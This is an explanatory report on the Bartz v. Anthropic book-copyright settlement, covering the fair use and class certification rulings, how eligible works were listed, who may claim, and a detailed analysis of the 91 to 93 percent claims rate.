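# Claims in the Bartz v. Anthropic book settlement: how many works were claimed, who shares the money, and what happens to the rest

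## The lawsuit, the settlement and the court's review

By April 16, 2026, authors, publishers and other rights holders had filed claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 books covered by Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, or 91.3 percent. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín relied on that figure three months later in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

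The settlement ended *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action in the federal court in San Francisco. Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude, which runs on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by processing enormous amounts of it. In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same grievance, and the outcome binds all of them except those who leave the class in time. The class here is the people and companies that own the right to copy the listed books, mostly authors and publishers. The settlement pays the same amount for each listed book, which it calls a "work", regardless of how many owners share the payment. That amount is about $3,000 before lawyers' fees and costs.

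### Who sued, and over what

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson filed the suit on August 19, 2024. They accused Anthropic of copying their books without permission to stock a private library and to train its models. Two companies that Bartz and Johnson use to market their work joined the case later.

Judge William Alsup, who had the case until the end of 2025, set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Early in 2021 the Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis, or LibGen, a pirate library of ebooks and scans. In July 2022 the company added at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, or PiLiMi. Anthropic could have bought books, but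 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog". From 2024 the company bought millions of print books, mostly in bulk and often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Alsup's *Order on Class Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) traces PiLiMi back to LibGen. Third parties copied LibGen and built on it to create an improved pirate library, Z-Library. The FBI shut Z-Library down, but someone had already mirrored it as PiLiMi. Anthropic's engineers compared PiLiMi's seven million files with the LibGen files they already had and took only the two million they lacked. Seven million copies became a list of 482,460 works because the totals count files, including duplicates, and most of the books behind those files never met the conditions for joining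 the class.

Neither library was part of the case at the start. The *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), by the authors' lawyers at Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, says that Anthropic resisted their requests for evidence and did not reveal either source until just before the briefing on fair use and class certification.

### The fair use ruling

Under US copyright law, the fair use exception lets someone copy a protected work without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work. Anthropic asked Alsup to rule before trial that its copying qualified. On June 23, 2025, he ruled separately on each thing the company had done with the books.

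Alsup ruled that training was fair use. He called it "transformative" because the models used the books to map statistical relationships between fragments of text and then to write something new. The authors objected that such models would flood the market with competing books. Alsup compared this objection to complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write. His ruling depended heavily on the fact that the authors did not allege that Claude ever gave users infringing copies of their books. He wrote that such a claim would make a different case.

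Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, for the narrower reason that each digital file replaced one destroyed paper copy and stayed inside the company.

For the pirated library, Alsup found that all four factors weighed against fair use. Anthropic argued that because it had downloaded the files to train models, and the training was fair use, the downloads were too. But the company had kept the files even after deciding never to train on them, and Alsup treated building a permanent library as a separate use, in which each pirated copy displaced a sale. Buying a book later did not cancel liability for having pirated it, though it might affect the damages. He sent the piracy claim to trial.

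Alsup held that "the training use was a fair use", in an order that also describes Anthropic training models on parts of the pirated collections. But he refused to let the training excuse the way the company had obtained the files. The usual summary of the ruling, that training on lawfully acquired books is fair use, is narrower than his wording. It appears in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide from the Authors Guild, the American writers' organization. For a developer that buys its books, both readings lead to the same result.

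Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, described the training ruling as a landmark showing that training AI on books is fair use, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026). The Authors Guild points out that Alsup certified the class for piracy alone, so the training ruling applies only to the named plaintiffs, Bartz, Graeber and Johnson. It was one trial judge's decision, and the settlement closed the case before an appeals court could review it.

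### From class certification to a deal

The authors had proposed a class for pirated books and another for books that Anthropic bought and scanned. On July 17, 2025, Alsup certified a single class, for owners of books in the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads, and left out Books3 and the scanned books. Anthropic had argued that matching millions of files to their owners would be a nightmare. Alsup thought the company's catalogs, together with copyright registrations, made the job manageable.

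Certification increased the possible damages because US copyright law allows damages within a set range for each work, without proof of actual loss. Alsup gave the range in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025): $200 per work if the infringer reasonably believed its copying was lawful, $750 as the ordinary minimum, and up to $150,000 if it infringed willfully. For 482,460 works, the total could have been anywhere from about $96 million to about $72 billion. The authors could also have lost and received nothing.

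Anthropic tried that summer to stop the trial, set for December 1. It asked Alsup for permission to appeal early, petitioned the federal appeals court to review the class certification, and asked both courts to pause the case. Alsup refused on August 11. An earlier round of mediation had failed, but a second, under the former federal judge Layn Phillips, produced a binding term sheet on August 25, 2025, four days before the deadline for gathering evidence. The parties signed the full agreement on September 5.

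Besides paying the settlement, Anthropic promised to destroy its LibGen and PiLiMi files and every copy made from them, once it is no longer legally required to preserve them. It also stated that no part of either collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. This seems to conflict with the fair use order, in which Alsup, reading the record in the authors' favor, found that the company had trained models on portions of both. The explanation may be that those models were never released commercially.

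### How a class settlement becomes binding

Most people bound by a class settlement had no part in negotiating it, so a judge has to approve it. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out the stages of approval.

The parties first ask for preliminary approval. At this stage, the judge decides only whether final approval looks likely enough to justify putting the deal to the class. Alsup withheld preliminary approval at the first hearing, on September 8. Publishers Weekly's *Judge Gives Preliminary Approval to Anthropic Settlement* (2025) reports that he wanted to know how the lawyers would reach everyone in the class and how authors and publishers would split the money. He then sent the two sides 34 written questions. They answered in 53 pages, and the authors' lawyers added a detailed plan for dividing the fund. Alsup granted preliminary approval on September 25.

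The rule next requires the best notice practicable, including individual notice to every member who can be identified with reasonable effort. It does not require that every member actually see a notice. Notices from JND Legal Administration, the firm that runs the settlement, went to 506,194 potential members without being returned as undeliverable. Those people were linked to 99.5 percent of the listed works.

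Each member then had four options:

| Option | Deadline | Payment | Right to sue over the settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a claim | March 30, 2026 | Yes, if the claim is valid | Lost |
| Opt out | February 9, 2026 | None | Kept |
| Object | February 9, 2026 | Only through a claim | Lost if the court approves the deal |
| Do nothing | None | Only if a co-owner's claim names the member | Lost |

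Class members could object by writing to the judge to argue that the deal should be rejected or changed. Objectors stayed in the class and could also file a claim in case the objection failed. Anthropic Copyright Settlement warned in a sample email notice that a co-owner could opt a work out even if the recipient wanted to be paid for it. An owner who had opted out could bring the work back until March 9, and Alsup barred anyone from demanding money from co-owners for bringing a work back.

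As of April 2026, no one had filed a claim for about 42,000 works. Owners had opted a small number of these out of the settlement. Owners of the rest gave up their legal claims against Anthropic, whether they had decided not to file or had never heard of the case.

Missing the opt-out deadline had the same effect, with narrow exceptions. Martínez-Olguín accepted late requests from two co-authors, an aunt and nephew named Esquivel and Castells. They had learned of the settlement within days of the deadline, and Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and could not read the English notice, had then suffered a stroke. The judge rejected the other late requests, including one from Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer who wrote on June 30, after JND had mailed three notices to his known address.

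After the deadlines, the judge holds a fairness hearing, reads the objections and decides whether the settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Final approval turns the agreement into a court judgment. Martínez-Olguín granted final approval on July 20, 2026, overruled every objection and dismissed the lawsuit for good.

### What class members gave up

The release, in which class members give up claims, covers only works on the list and only conduct before August 25, 2025, the day the parties signed the term sheet. The authors' lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, said it covers claims arising from Anthropic's past torrenting, meaning its downloads through a file-sharing network. Alsup read it more widely, as giving up all claims "broadly related to past AI inputs", up to the point at which a model produces output. *Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval* (2025),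 by Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that represents authors, also notes that the release is broader than the piracy claim that was heading for trial.

The difference could matter to an author whose listed book Anthropic also bought, scanned and used for training in 2024. Under Alsup's reading, the settlement ends the author's claim over that scanning and training, though the claim might survive under the lawyers' narrower description. Martínez-Olguín quoted Alsup's account when she approved the deal, so it is safer to assume the wider reading. The claim may not have been worth much after the fair use ruling, but that ruling had not decided it for the whole class.

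According to both accounts, the settlement leaves some claims open. A class member can still sue if Claude produces text that infringes a book, even if it did so before August 2025. The release doesn't cover anything Anthropic does with the books on or after August 25, 2025, including copying them again. Owners of books that aren't on the list gave up no claims.

### Dates, and why sources disagree about them

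The deadlines moved several times. An early class notice from Anthropic Copyright Settlement set January 7, 2026, for opting out and objecting, and March 23 for claims. Later versions moved the opt-out deadline to January 15 and then January 29, the date the Authors Guild's page still listed in its update of November 23, 2026. The final deadlines were February 9 for opt-outs and March 30 for claims, according to the official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic PBC*.

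The case also changed judges. In December 2025, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (2025), Alsup repeated his months-old plan to take inactive status, now only days away. He left the lawyers' fee request to his successor, and Martínez-Olguín took over the case. Alsup had set the fairness hearing for April 23, 2026, and UC Press' *Anthropic Settlement FAQ*, a page for authors at the University of California's publishing house, still gave that date on April 9. Martínez-Olguín held the hearing on May 14, so the April 16 count came one week before the original date and four weeks before the actual one.

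| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 19, 2024 | Bartz, Graeber and Johnson sue Anthropic |
| June 23, 2025 | Alsup rules on fair use |
| July 17, 2025 | Alsup certifies the class |
| August 25, 2025 | The parties sign a term sheet; the release covers conduct before this date |
| September 5, 2025 | The parties sign the full agreement |
| September 25, 2025 | Alsup grants preliminary approval |
| December 2025 | Alsup, days from inactive status, leaves the fee request to his successor; Martínez-Olguín later takes over |
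| February 9, 2026 | Final deadline to opt out or object |
| March 9, 2026 | Deadline to bring an opted-out work back |
| March 30, 2026 | Final deadline to file a claim |
| April 16, 2026 | Claims stand at 440,490 works |
| May 14, 2026 | Martínez-Olguín holds the fairness hearing, first set for April 23 |
| July 20, 2026 | Martínez-Olguín grants final approval |
| Week of November 23, 2026 | Scheduled start of payments |

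## Which books are covered and who may claim them

The claims rate is the share of books on the Works List that were claimed. The Works List is the fixed list of books that the settlement pays for. Anthropic pirated several times as many books as are on the list. Most of the others were left off because their copyrights were not registered in the United States, or were registered too late.

### The conditions for a listed book

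Alsup wrote the conditions into the class definition in July 2025, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California kept them at final approval. A book has to meet all four:

- Anthropic downloaded it from LibGen or PiLiMi.
- It has an ISBN, the standard number for a particular edition of a book, or an ASIN, the number Amazon gives to items it sells.
- Someone registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of first publication.
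- The registration came either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of first publication.

Alsup left out Books3 because its files carried less information about titles and authors, and their text was more often incomplete. This excluded a book by one of the plaintiffs, Kirk Wallace Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, which appears only among the Books3 downloads in the class certification order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Alsup also told the lawyers to drop any book for which the pirate site had supplied an empty file.

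The ISBN or ASIN is used to identify a book. With either number, the lawyers could find the book's commercial record and then its copyright registration, which lists the author and the owner. Some objectors complained that the ISBN requirement excludes journal articles.

The registration deadlines come from two sections of the Copyright Act. Under section 412, an owner can collect statutory damages, an amount within a range set by law, only if they registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Other owners have to prove what the copying cost them. Under section 410(c), courts presume that a copyright is valid and the facts on its certificate are true if the owner registered within five years of publication.

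Both rules made it easier to try all the members' claims together. The plaintiffs could rely on the certificates instead of proving basic facts for each of hundreds of thousands of books. Every member could also seek statutory damages, so none were limited to their proven losses.

The Authors Guild reduces the two deadlines to a simpler test. The owner must have registered within three months of publication, or else within five years of publication and before August 10, 2022, which the Guild treats as the download date. Some invented examples, all for books with an ISBN that Anthropic downloaded in the summer of 2022:

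| First published | Registered | Eligible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | June 2019 | Yes | Within five years and before the download |
| Late June 2022 | August 20, 2022 | Yes | Within three months of publication |
| January 2022 | October 2022 | No | After the download and more than three months after publication |
| 2008 | 2016 | No | More than five years after publication |
| 2016 | Never | No | No registration |

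### From seven million files to 482,460 works

Alsup certified the class on condition that the authors' lawyers produce a list of the books by September 1, 2025. *Declaration of Court Appointed Class Counsel Rachel Geman and Justin A. Nelson* (2025) explains how the lawyers and their experts built the list from the roughly seven million files.

They first looked for an ISBN in the text of each file. If they found one, they looked it up in Bowker, the publishing industry's main database of book information. If they didn't, they searched Bowker for a record matching both the title and the author that users of the pirate library had entered. They then used the Bowker record to look for a registration at the Copyright Office.

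Next they checked each match against the text of the book by counting how often the title appeared, looking for the author's name, and checking for a publication date near a copyright symbol. Many of the remaining records pointed to the same ISBN or registration, and merging them cut their number by about half. Some publishers reviewed samples by hand, and the lawyers adjusted their software in response.

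The draft list sent to Anthropic on September 1 had about 465,000 works. Anthropic had until September 15 to propose changes, and the final list had 482,460. The $1.5 billion covered up to 500,000 works, with another $3,000 due for each work beyond that. Anthropic could have added some 17,000 more books, and been released from claims over them, for the same price. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser argued that its failure to do so "strongly suggests that the Works List is robust". This suggests that Anthropic knew of few eligible books that the lawyers had missed. But Anthropic had only two weeks to look, and both sides would have missed any book that neither could match to its registration.

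The settlement website's FAQ gives a rough account of where the other files went. The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live*, a post on a romance-fiction site, repeats the figures:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Files downloaded | 7 million |
| Duplicates | 3 million |
| Works in languages other than English, most without US registration | 2.5 million |
| Works in English | 1.5 million |
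| Works on the final list | 482,460 |

*The Anthropic Class Action Settlement*, from Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about publishing scams, draws on the same FAQ and puts duplicates at about 40 percent.

No owner lost a payment because of duplicates. Anthropic downloaded Johnson's *The Feather Thief* once from LibGen and twice from PiLiMi, but US law allows only one award of statutory damages per work in a lawsuit, however many copies the infringer made. But about seven in eight of the roughly four million distinct works were left off the list. The books claimed by April 2026 make up about 11 percent of those four million.

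The FAQ figures don't separate English-language books that were never registered from those registered too late. Corrupted and empty files were also excluded, but they probably account for few of the exclusions. Anthropic's expert, who had a strong incentive to find such files, cited only ten that contained no book among the five million from LibGen.

Many authors discovered the piracy through *The Atlantic*'s search tool for LibGen's catalog, but then couldn't find their books on the Works List. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Q&A* (2025) explains that the magazine compiled its data in March 2025, years after Anthropic's downloads. A book in the search tool may have been added to LibGen after Anthropic downloaded its copies.

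#### What counts as one work

The lawyers count works by copyright registration number rather than ISBN, because a book has a different ISBN for each edition and format, such as hardcover and ebook. Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* tells owners not to worry if some of their ISBNs are missing. If the ISBN and registration number in an entry belong to different books, the settlement covers the book with that registration number.

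A class member named Houghton objected that the list was unclear because it contained multiple "Unique IDs". JND, the settlement administrator, generates these numbers for filing claims, and it had received two claims from Houghton under different IDs. Martínez-Olguín overruled the objection. The IDs are only an administrative tool, and each registration number appears on the list once, so extra IDs do not increase the total of 482,460.

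#### Why the list is closed

Under Alsup's original definition, a book that met the conditions was in the class even if the lawyers had missed it. Its owner might then have received no notice, and it would have been unclear whether the settlement had ended the owner's claims. Alsup removed this doubt in the preliminary approval opinion of the US District Court for the Northern District of California by adding that "only works included on the Works List are in the Class". The science fiction and fantasy writers' association, SFWA, confirms in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Anthropic/AI Settlement* that there is no process for adding a book.

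The two sides also agreed, for the purposes of the settlement, that every listed book meets the conditions. Claimants only have to show that they own the right to reproduce a book, not when they registered it or that Anthropic downloaded it.

### Legal and beneficial owners

Copyright consists of several rights that an author can sell or license separately, so two parties can own rights in the same book. The settlement concerns only the exclusive right to reproduce the book. In a typical publishing contract, the author grants that right to a publisher in exchange for royalties. This makes the publisher the right's legal owner and the author what Anthropic Copyright Settlement calls a "beneficial owner." The law lets the author sue as well because pirated copies can reduce those royalties.

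Charles Graeber, for example, is a beneficial owner of *The Good Nurse* because in 2007 a publisher agreed to pay him royalties for the exclusive right to reproduce the book in English, in print, audio and electronic formats. He has this status even though the copyright certificate names him as the claimant. Film companies later bought rights in the book, but Graeber kept any publishing rights he still had, so the film deal gives them no share in the settlement.

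Some books have a sole owner, who can claim the whole payment. The owner may be a self-published author, an author whose rights have reverted from the publisher, or a publisher that commissioned the book as work for hire. Other authors hold their rights through a company. Bartz and Johnson had transferred theirs to companies they controlled, so Alsup accepted those companies as class representatives rather than the two writers individually.

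Penguin Random House's *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors* (2026) advises the author and the publisher to each file a claim when both have rights to a book. One claim does not cancel the other, and the author and publisher split the payment evenly by default. A publisher cannot file on an author's behalf.

Lea Bishop, a law professor, argued in an objection that the damages belonged to authors and that publishers had "inserted themselves" into the case after the lawyers had gathered their evidence. The timing counts against at least part of this, because Alsup's certification order, issued more than a month before the settlement, already included legal owners. He wrote that he wanted to cover everyone who owned the right to make copies. Publishers' membership in the class therefore did not depend on later negotiations.

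### The owners who asked to be let in

Nearly thirty objectors and commenters asked the court to widen the class or add books to the list. Eight were Italian publishers, among them Garzanti, Longanesi and Bollati Boringhieri. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser summarized the complaint about foreign books as an argument that the law may protect these works even without registration. An Italian novelist owns the copyright from the moment of writing and has little reason to register it in the United States. Other objectors said the registration requirement would hurt independent authors and small publishers, who often don't register, and authors whose publishers had promised to register but hadn't.

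Natasha Grace asked the lawyers to add books she had registered as a group. They replied that she had no standing to object over unlisted works, but didn't explain why the books were missing. The books were probably left out because a group registration puts several books under one number, while the list allows one number per work. Matthew Chase wanted to add books connected to his pseudonym, and an objector named Pinder also wanted a wider list.

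Martínez-Olguín overruled all of these objections, including those to the treatment of group registrations. People who own no listed book are not class members and cannot object. To class members who wanted more of their books included, she answered that claims over unlisted works are "preserved and unaffected by the Settlement". This applies even to a book that meets every condition and was left off the list by mistake.

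On the merits, she and the lawyers defended the registration rule by citing statutory damages and the presumption of validity. Those reasons explain why the class was easier to manage without unregistered books, but they don't resolve the complaint about fairness, because Anthropic copied registered and unregistered books in the same way. Writer Beware urged every eligible author to take part, but still found "significant unfairness" central to the deal.

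A wider class would also have made the settlement much more expensive. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes that Anthropic would owe $3,000 for each work above 500,000. At that rate, another million books would have added nearly $3 billion, and Anthropic had never agreed to a deal of that size.

### What the right to sue is worth

The value of a preserved claim depends mainly on when the owner registered the book. The invented book from 2008, registered in 2016, misses the five-year limit and so isn't on the list. But because it was registered before the piracy, its owner can still seek statutory damages of up to $150,000, and loses only the automatic presumption that the copyright is valid. The owner of a fully eligible book that the lawyers overlooked can seek the same damages. Either owner could win far more than $3,000, or could spend heavily on a lawsuit and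 lose. Several authors who opted out of the settlement have taken that risk and sued Anthropic and other AI companies for individual awards.

Section 412 prevents owners from recovering statutory damages or lawyers' fees if they never registered, or if they registered only after the download and more than three months after publication. American authors must also register before they can sue. Registering now would meet that requirement but would not restore statutory damages. Foreign works are exempt from the requirement, but the limit on damages still applies to them, so the Italian publishers gain little from the exemption.

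That leaves their actual losses, which may be tiny. At the hearing on preliminary approval, Alsup explained why $3,000 was a good result for the class by imagining Anthropic buying books at a library sale for a dollar each and scanning them. He suggested that damages might be only "$1 or $5 or $10". The point applies even more to unregistered books, whose owners have no statutory minimum. An owner might prove a larger loss, such as a missed licensing fee, but the likely recovery for a single book would rarely justify a federal lawsuit.

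An author whose publisher was supposed to register the book but didn't may do better by pursuing the publisher. The Authors Guild says such an author may have a claim for breach of contract. The loss is roughly the author's share of the settlement payment, so it is fairly easy to calculate. But the contract must have required the publisher to register the book, which many small presses leave to the author, and the publisher must still exist. One writer who commented on Writer Beware's post said a former publisher had broken a promise to register and had since gone out of business.

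Macmillan, a large trade publisher, told authors and agents who asked about unregistered books that the failure to register them was "largely our mistake". It promised to pay authors whose books were left out for this reason what they would have received under the settlement. In April 2026, Writer Beware, quoting the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch, knew of no other publisher that had done the same. The Authors Guild said in its November update that it hoped others would follow.

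Macmillan first has to find out whether Anthropic downloaded each book. Authors can search LibGen's catalog, but a match does not prove that the book was in the 2021 download, and Writer Beware knows of no public way to search PiLiMi. Anthropic gave all seven million files to the authors' lawyers, who may be able to check for books that neither Macmillan nor its authors can trace.

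## What the April 2026 filing counted

On April 16, 2026, seventeen days after the deadline for claims, the authors' lawyers gave the court an updated count, with a declaration by Jennifer Keough of JND. JND had received 119,876 claims covering 440,490 works, a claims rate of 91.3 percent, up from 54 percent four weeks earlier. The other 41,970 works remained unclaimed.

The rate does not measure the share of authors who filed, or of authors and publishers together, and neither figure is public. The lawyers gave the rate as it stood "at present", according to *Bartz class reports 91 percent claim rate in US Anthropic settlement* (2026) from MLex, a news service that covers regulation, and the count kept rising after April.

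### One claim is enough

The Authors Guild told authors in its *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) that a work counts as claimed once any one of its rights holders has filed. A second claim from a co-owner may affect how the owners divide the payment, but it doesn't change the claims rate. An author who did not file still gets paid if the publisher did.

This way of counting suits a settlement that pays by the work, because to set the payment the lawyers need to know only how many works will share the fund. But counting this way makes the claims rate a poor guide to how many people took part.

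Suppose the Works List had only ten books. One publisher holds rights in nine of them, each by a different author, and the tenth is self-published, so there are eleven rights holders: the publisher and the ten authors. If the publisher files a single claim for its nine books and nobody else files, the claims rate is 90 percent, although only 1 of the 11 rights holders filed.

The rate would be the same if the nine authors had filed and the publisher had not, or if all ten had:

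| Who files | Works claimed | Claims filed | Rights holders who filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher only | 9 of 10 (90%) | 1 | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| The nine authors only | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| The publisher and the nine authors | 9 of 10 (90%) | 10 | 10 of 11 (91%) |

In every row the self-published author gets nothing, because no co-owner could have claimed the tenth book. An author with a traditional publisher could be paid if either of them filed a claim, while a sole owner had to file one personally.

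A group registration can also make many books count as a single work. The novelist Victoria Pinder told the court that she had registered more than 40 independently published novels under one group registration, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026). Under the settlement, those novels are one claimable work with one payment, so a claim for all of them would add only one to the 440,490.

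### Claims are not people

The figure of 119,876 is the number of claims, as Hershberger (2026) reported in *Nearly All Works Claimed in Anthropic Suit* for the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch. Reuters' *Thousands of authors seek share of Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) instead refers to "nearly 120,000 authors and other copyright holders", which would be accurate only if each of them had filed exactly one claim.

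The number of people and companies that filed is probably somewhat below 119,876. At least one person, the objector Houghton, filed twice, and the lawyers' earlier wording suggests that a "claim" is a form. The Bartz v. Anthropic parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed in January, reported 56,798 claims and added that 28,554 "claim form submissions" had included information about other rights holders. The lawyers did not say how many people or companies filed more than once.

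JND could also use those 28,554 forms, about half of the January total, to contact co-owners who might not have heard of the settlement. Each co-owner who then filed raised the number of claims by one without changing the claims rate.

Dividing 440,490 works by 119,876 claims gives about 3.7 works per claim. The average form must have listed at least that many, because a book claimed by both its author and its publisher appears on two forms but counts only once among the works. The average is also a poor guide to a typical claimant, since one form might list a single novel and another a large publisher's whole catalog.

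### Why 24 percent is not a response rate

A response rate can't be calculated by dividing the number of claims by the 506,194 potential class members whose notices were not returned as undeliverable, because neither number measures what a response rate needs. That division gives about 24 percent, far below the headline rate.

The 119,876 figure includes repeat filings and may include people who never received a notice from JND, since many people heard about the settlement in other ways. By March 19 the settlement website had recorded 1,077,135 unique users, according to Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, about twice the number of delivered notices. Many of those visitors were presumably journalists, or authors whose books weren't on the list.

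The 506,194 figure is even less certain, because it counts only *potential* class members. JND gathered names and addresses from writers' groups, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office, Bowker, Amazon and web searches. Some of these people probably own no rights in a listed book, such as writers who wrote one for a publisher as work for hire. The figure also leaves out actual owners whom JND could not find or whose notices bounced. JND sent notices to 594,945 potential members, and the figure excludes about 89,000 of them because their addresses were bad.

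The Bartz v. Anthropic parties reported in January that publishers had provided contact details for more than 750,000 authors or other potential rights holders. That is more contacts than JND mailed for the whole list, although the publishers' contacts covered only about 320,000 works, or two-thirds of it. The most likely explanation is duplication, since an author with four books may appear four times.

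| Group | Size | 119,876 claims as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Potential members whose notices did not bounce | 506,194 | 24% |
| All potential members JND sent notices to | 594,945 | 20% |
| Contacts supplied by publishers | More than 750,000 | Less than 16% |

The lawyers have used "claims rate" loosely. In January, they and Anthropic reported claims for 161,691 works, which is 33.5 percent of the list, and immediately afterward put the rate at "nearly 20%". The 56,798 claims would be nearly 20 percent of about 290,000 people, but neither side mentioned a group of that size.

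Despite these problems, the numbers can support a rough inference. A majority of rights holders could have filed only if there were no more than about 240,000 of them, less than half the number of potential members JND apparently reached. JND's mailing list would then have to consist mostly of duplicates and people with no rights in a listed book. This is possible, but it seems more likely that a minority of rights holders filed and that their claims covered nearly all the works.

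An author who knew that the publisher was filing could reasonably have skipped the form, so a low response rate would not mean that most owners rejected the deal or had never heard of it. However, at least one publisher, Penguin Random House, told its authors to file their own claims.

### How many claims came from publishers

The lawyers have not published how many claims came from authors and how many from publishers. In January, they and Anthropic wrote only that both groups had filed claims, for educational and other books, from inside and outside the United States. The lawyers' March motion attributes the claims received by then to "authors and publishers" together, and their September update gives only a total number of works.

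Authors Alliance pointed out the gap on the day of the May hearing, writing that "we really don't know what percentage of authors or publishers" responded. It noted that some large publishers hold rights in tens of thousands of works and presumably knew about the case and filed. The share of rights holders who filed was therefore probably smaller than the share of works claimed.

This effect could be large. If five publishers each had rights in 40,000 listed works, with no overlap, five claims would cover 200,000 works, or 41 percent of the list. Those numbers are invented, and Authors Alliance did not estimate the effect. But the timing of the claims supports its argument. In March the lawyers were still waiting for some of the largest class members to file, and the claims that arrived after March 19 added about 8.6 works each, compared with about 2.7 for the earlier ones.

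Authors, their heirs and their companies nonetheless probably filed the great majority of the *claims*. Even if 5,000 publishers had filed two forms each, those would make up only 10,000 of the 119,876 claims, or about 8 percent. It is still quite possible that publishers' claims covered most of the works.

JND probably has the data to settle this. In September it sent every claimant a notice showing who else had claimed each title, according to the Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026). From the same records, JND could count how many works were claimed only by a publisher, only by an author, and by both. The publisher-only count would be the most useful for testing Authors Alliance's point, because the headline rate includes those works even though their authors didn't claim them, and so overstates author participation.

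### Which checks remained

The April report counted works for which someone had filed a claim. JND still had to establish whether the claims were valid, and not all claimants had uploaded supporting documents. A claim could fail because the claimant owned no rights in the book, or because a co-owner had validly opted the work out.

Failed claims reduce the number of claimed works less than the number of claims, because a work drops out only when every claim for it fails. If JND rejects an author's claim because the author signed away all rights, the book still counts as long as the publisher's claim is valid. Books with a single claimant are most at risk, and the lawyers have not reported how many such books there are.

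A work also still counts as claimed when its owners disagree over money. If two owners each want 60 percent of a payment, both have an interest in the book, and it remains claimed while they settle the split. Under the plan Martínez-Olguín approved, JND first tries to help them reach an agreement. If that fails, the dispute goes to the Special Master, Theodore K. Cheng.

These checks continued long after final approval. In a *Status Report* (2026) dated September 2, class counsel said that by September 4 JND would send all claimants a form listing their percentage share of each work, which they would have 30 days to contest. Class counsel were also reviewing requests from a small number of class members who had missed the March deadline, and planned to submit them to the judge.

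According to the settlement website, claimants with at least one work scheduled for payment should have received a notice on November 13 and had until November 20 to dispute a payment. A dispute would remove the work from the first distribution but leave it eligible for later ones. The first distribution can therefore cover fewer works than were claimed, even if every claim is valid.

### How the count changed after April

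The claims rate had risen to 92.77 percent by the fairness hearing on May 14, according to *Final Approval of Class Settlement Hearing in Bartz v. Anthropic recap* (2026) on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright lawsuits. On September 2, class counsel gave the "final number of Claimed Works" as 449,731, or 93.2 percent of the list.

| Date in 2026 | Works claimed | Claims rate | Works unclaimed |
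|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | 440,490 | 91.3% | 41,970 |
| May 14 | About 447,600 | 92.77% | About 34,900 |
| September 2 | 449,731 | 93.2% | 32,729 |

The May numbers of works are calculated from the percentage. November press reports of nearly 450,000 works match the September figure. The lawyers also used 449,731 to calculate the first payment per work, so it is the best number for most purposes. They allowed for a small change if the court accepted late claims.

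In its July approval order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California still used the April count, but gave the rate as "at least 91.3 percent", which remained accurate.

The lawyers did not explain why the count rose by 9,241 works after the deadline. JND may still have been processing forms that had arrived on time, particularly long lists from publishers, or it may have accepted some late ones. The late requests described in September cannot explain the rise, because the lawyers had not yet submitted them to the judge. The increase suggests that few works had dropped out because of invalid claims, since otherwise even more new works would have been needed to replace them.

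The increase of two percentage points reduced the number of unclaimed works by 22 percent. The lawyers did not update the number of claims in September, so the 3.7 works per claim and the 24 percent are still the latest figures.

Some of the remaining 32,729 works were unclaimed because their owners had opted out of the settlement, in 350 valid, timely opt-outs covering 1,802 works. Missing addresses could explain some others, since JND had no delivered notice for 2,346 works on the list. Even if all the works in both groups went unclaimed, that leaves more than 28,000 unclaimed works for which at least one notice had apparently arrived. Some of those notices may have gone to an old address or to someone who no longer had rights in the book, so some owners may not have known there was money to claim.

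## How claims rose from 12 to 91 percent, and how that compares

Nearly half of the listed books still had no claim eleven days before the deadline. The lawyers reported the number of claimed works to the court four times between October 2025 and April 2026, and about 176,000 works, or 40 percent of the April total, were included only in the last report.

| Date of count | Works claimed | Share of list | Claims filed | New works per new claim |
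|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 58,788 | 12.2% | – | – |
| January 14, 2026 | 161,691 | 33.5% | 56,798 | 2.8 |
| March 19, 2026 | 264,809 | 54.9% | 99,450 | 2.4 |
| April 16, 2026 | 440,490 | 91.3% | 119,876 | 8.6 |

The last column shows the number of works added per claim added since the previous count. The January figure covers everything up to that date.

The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World took the October figure from a status report and called it "a decent, respectable start". JND did not send its letters and emails until December 1, so these early claimants must have heard about the settlement elsewhere, such as from the news, a writers' group or a publisher.

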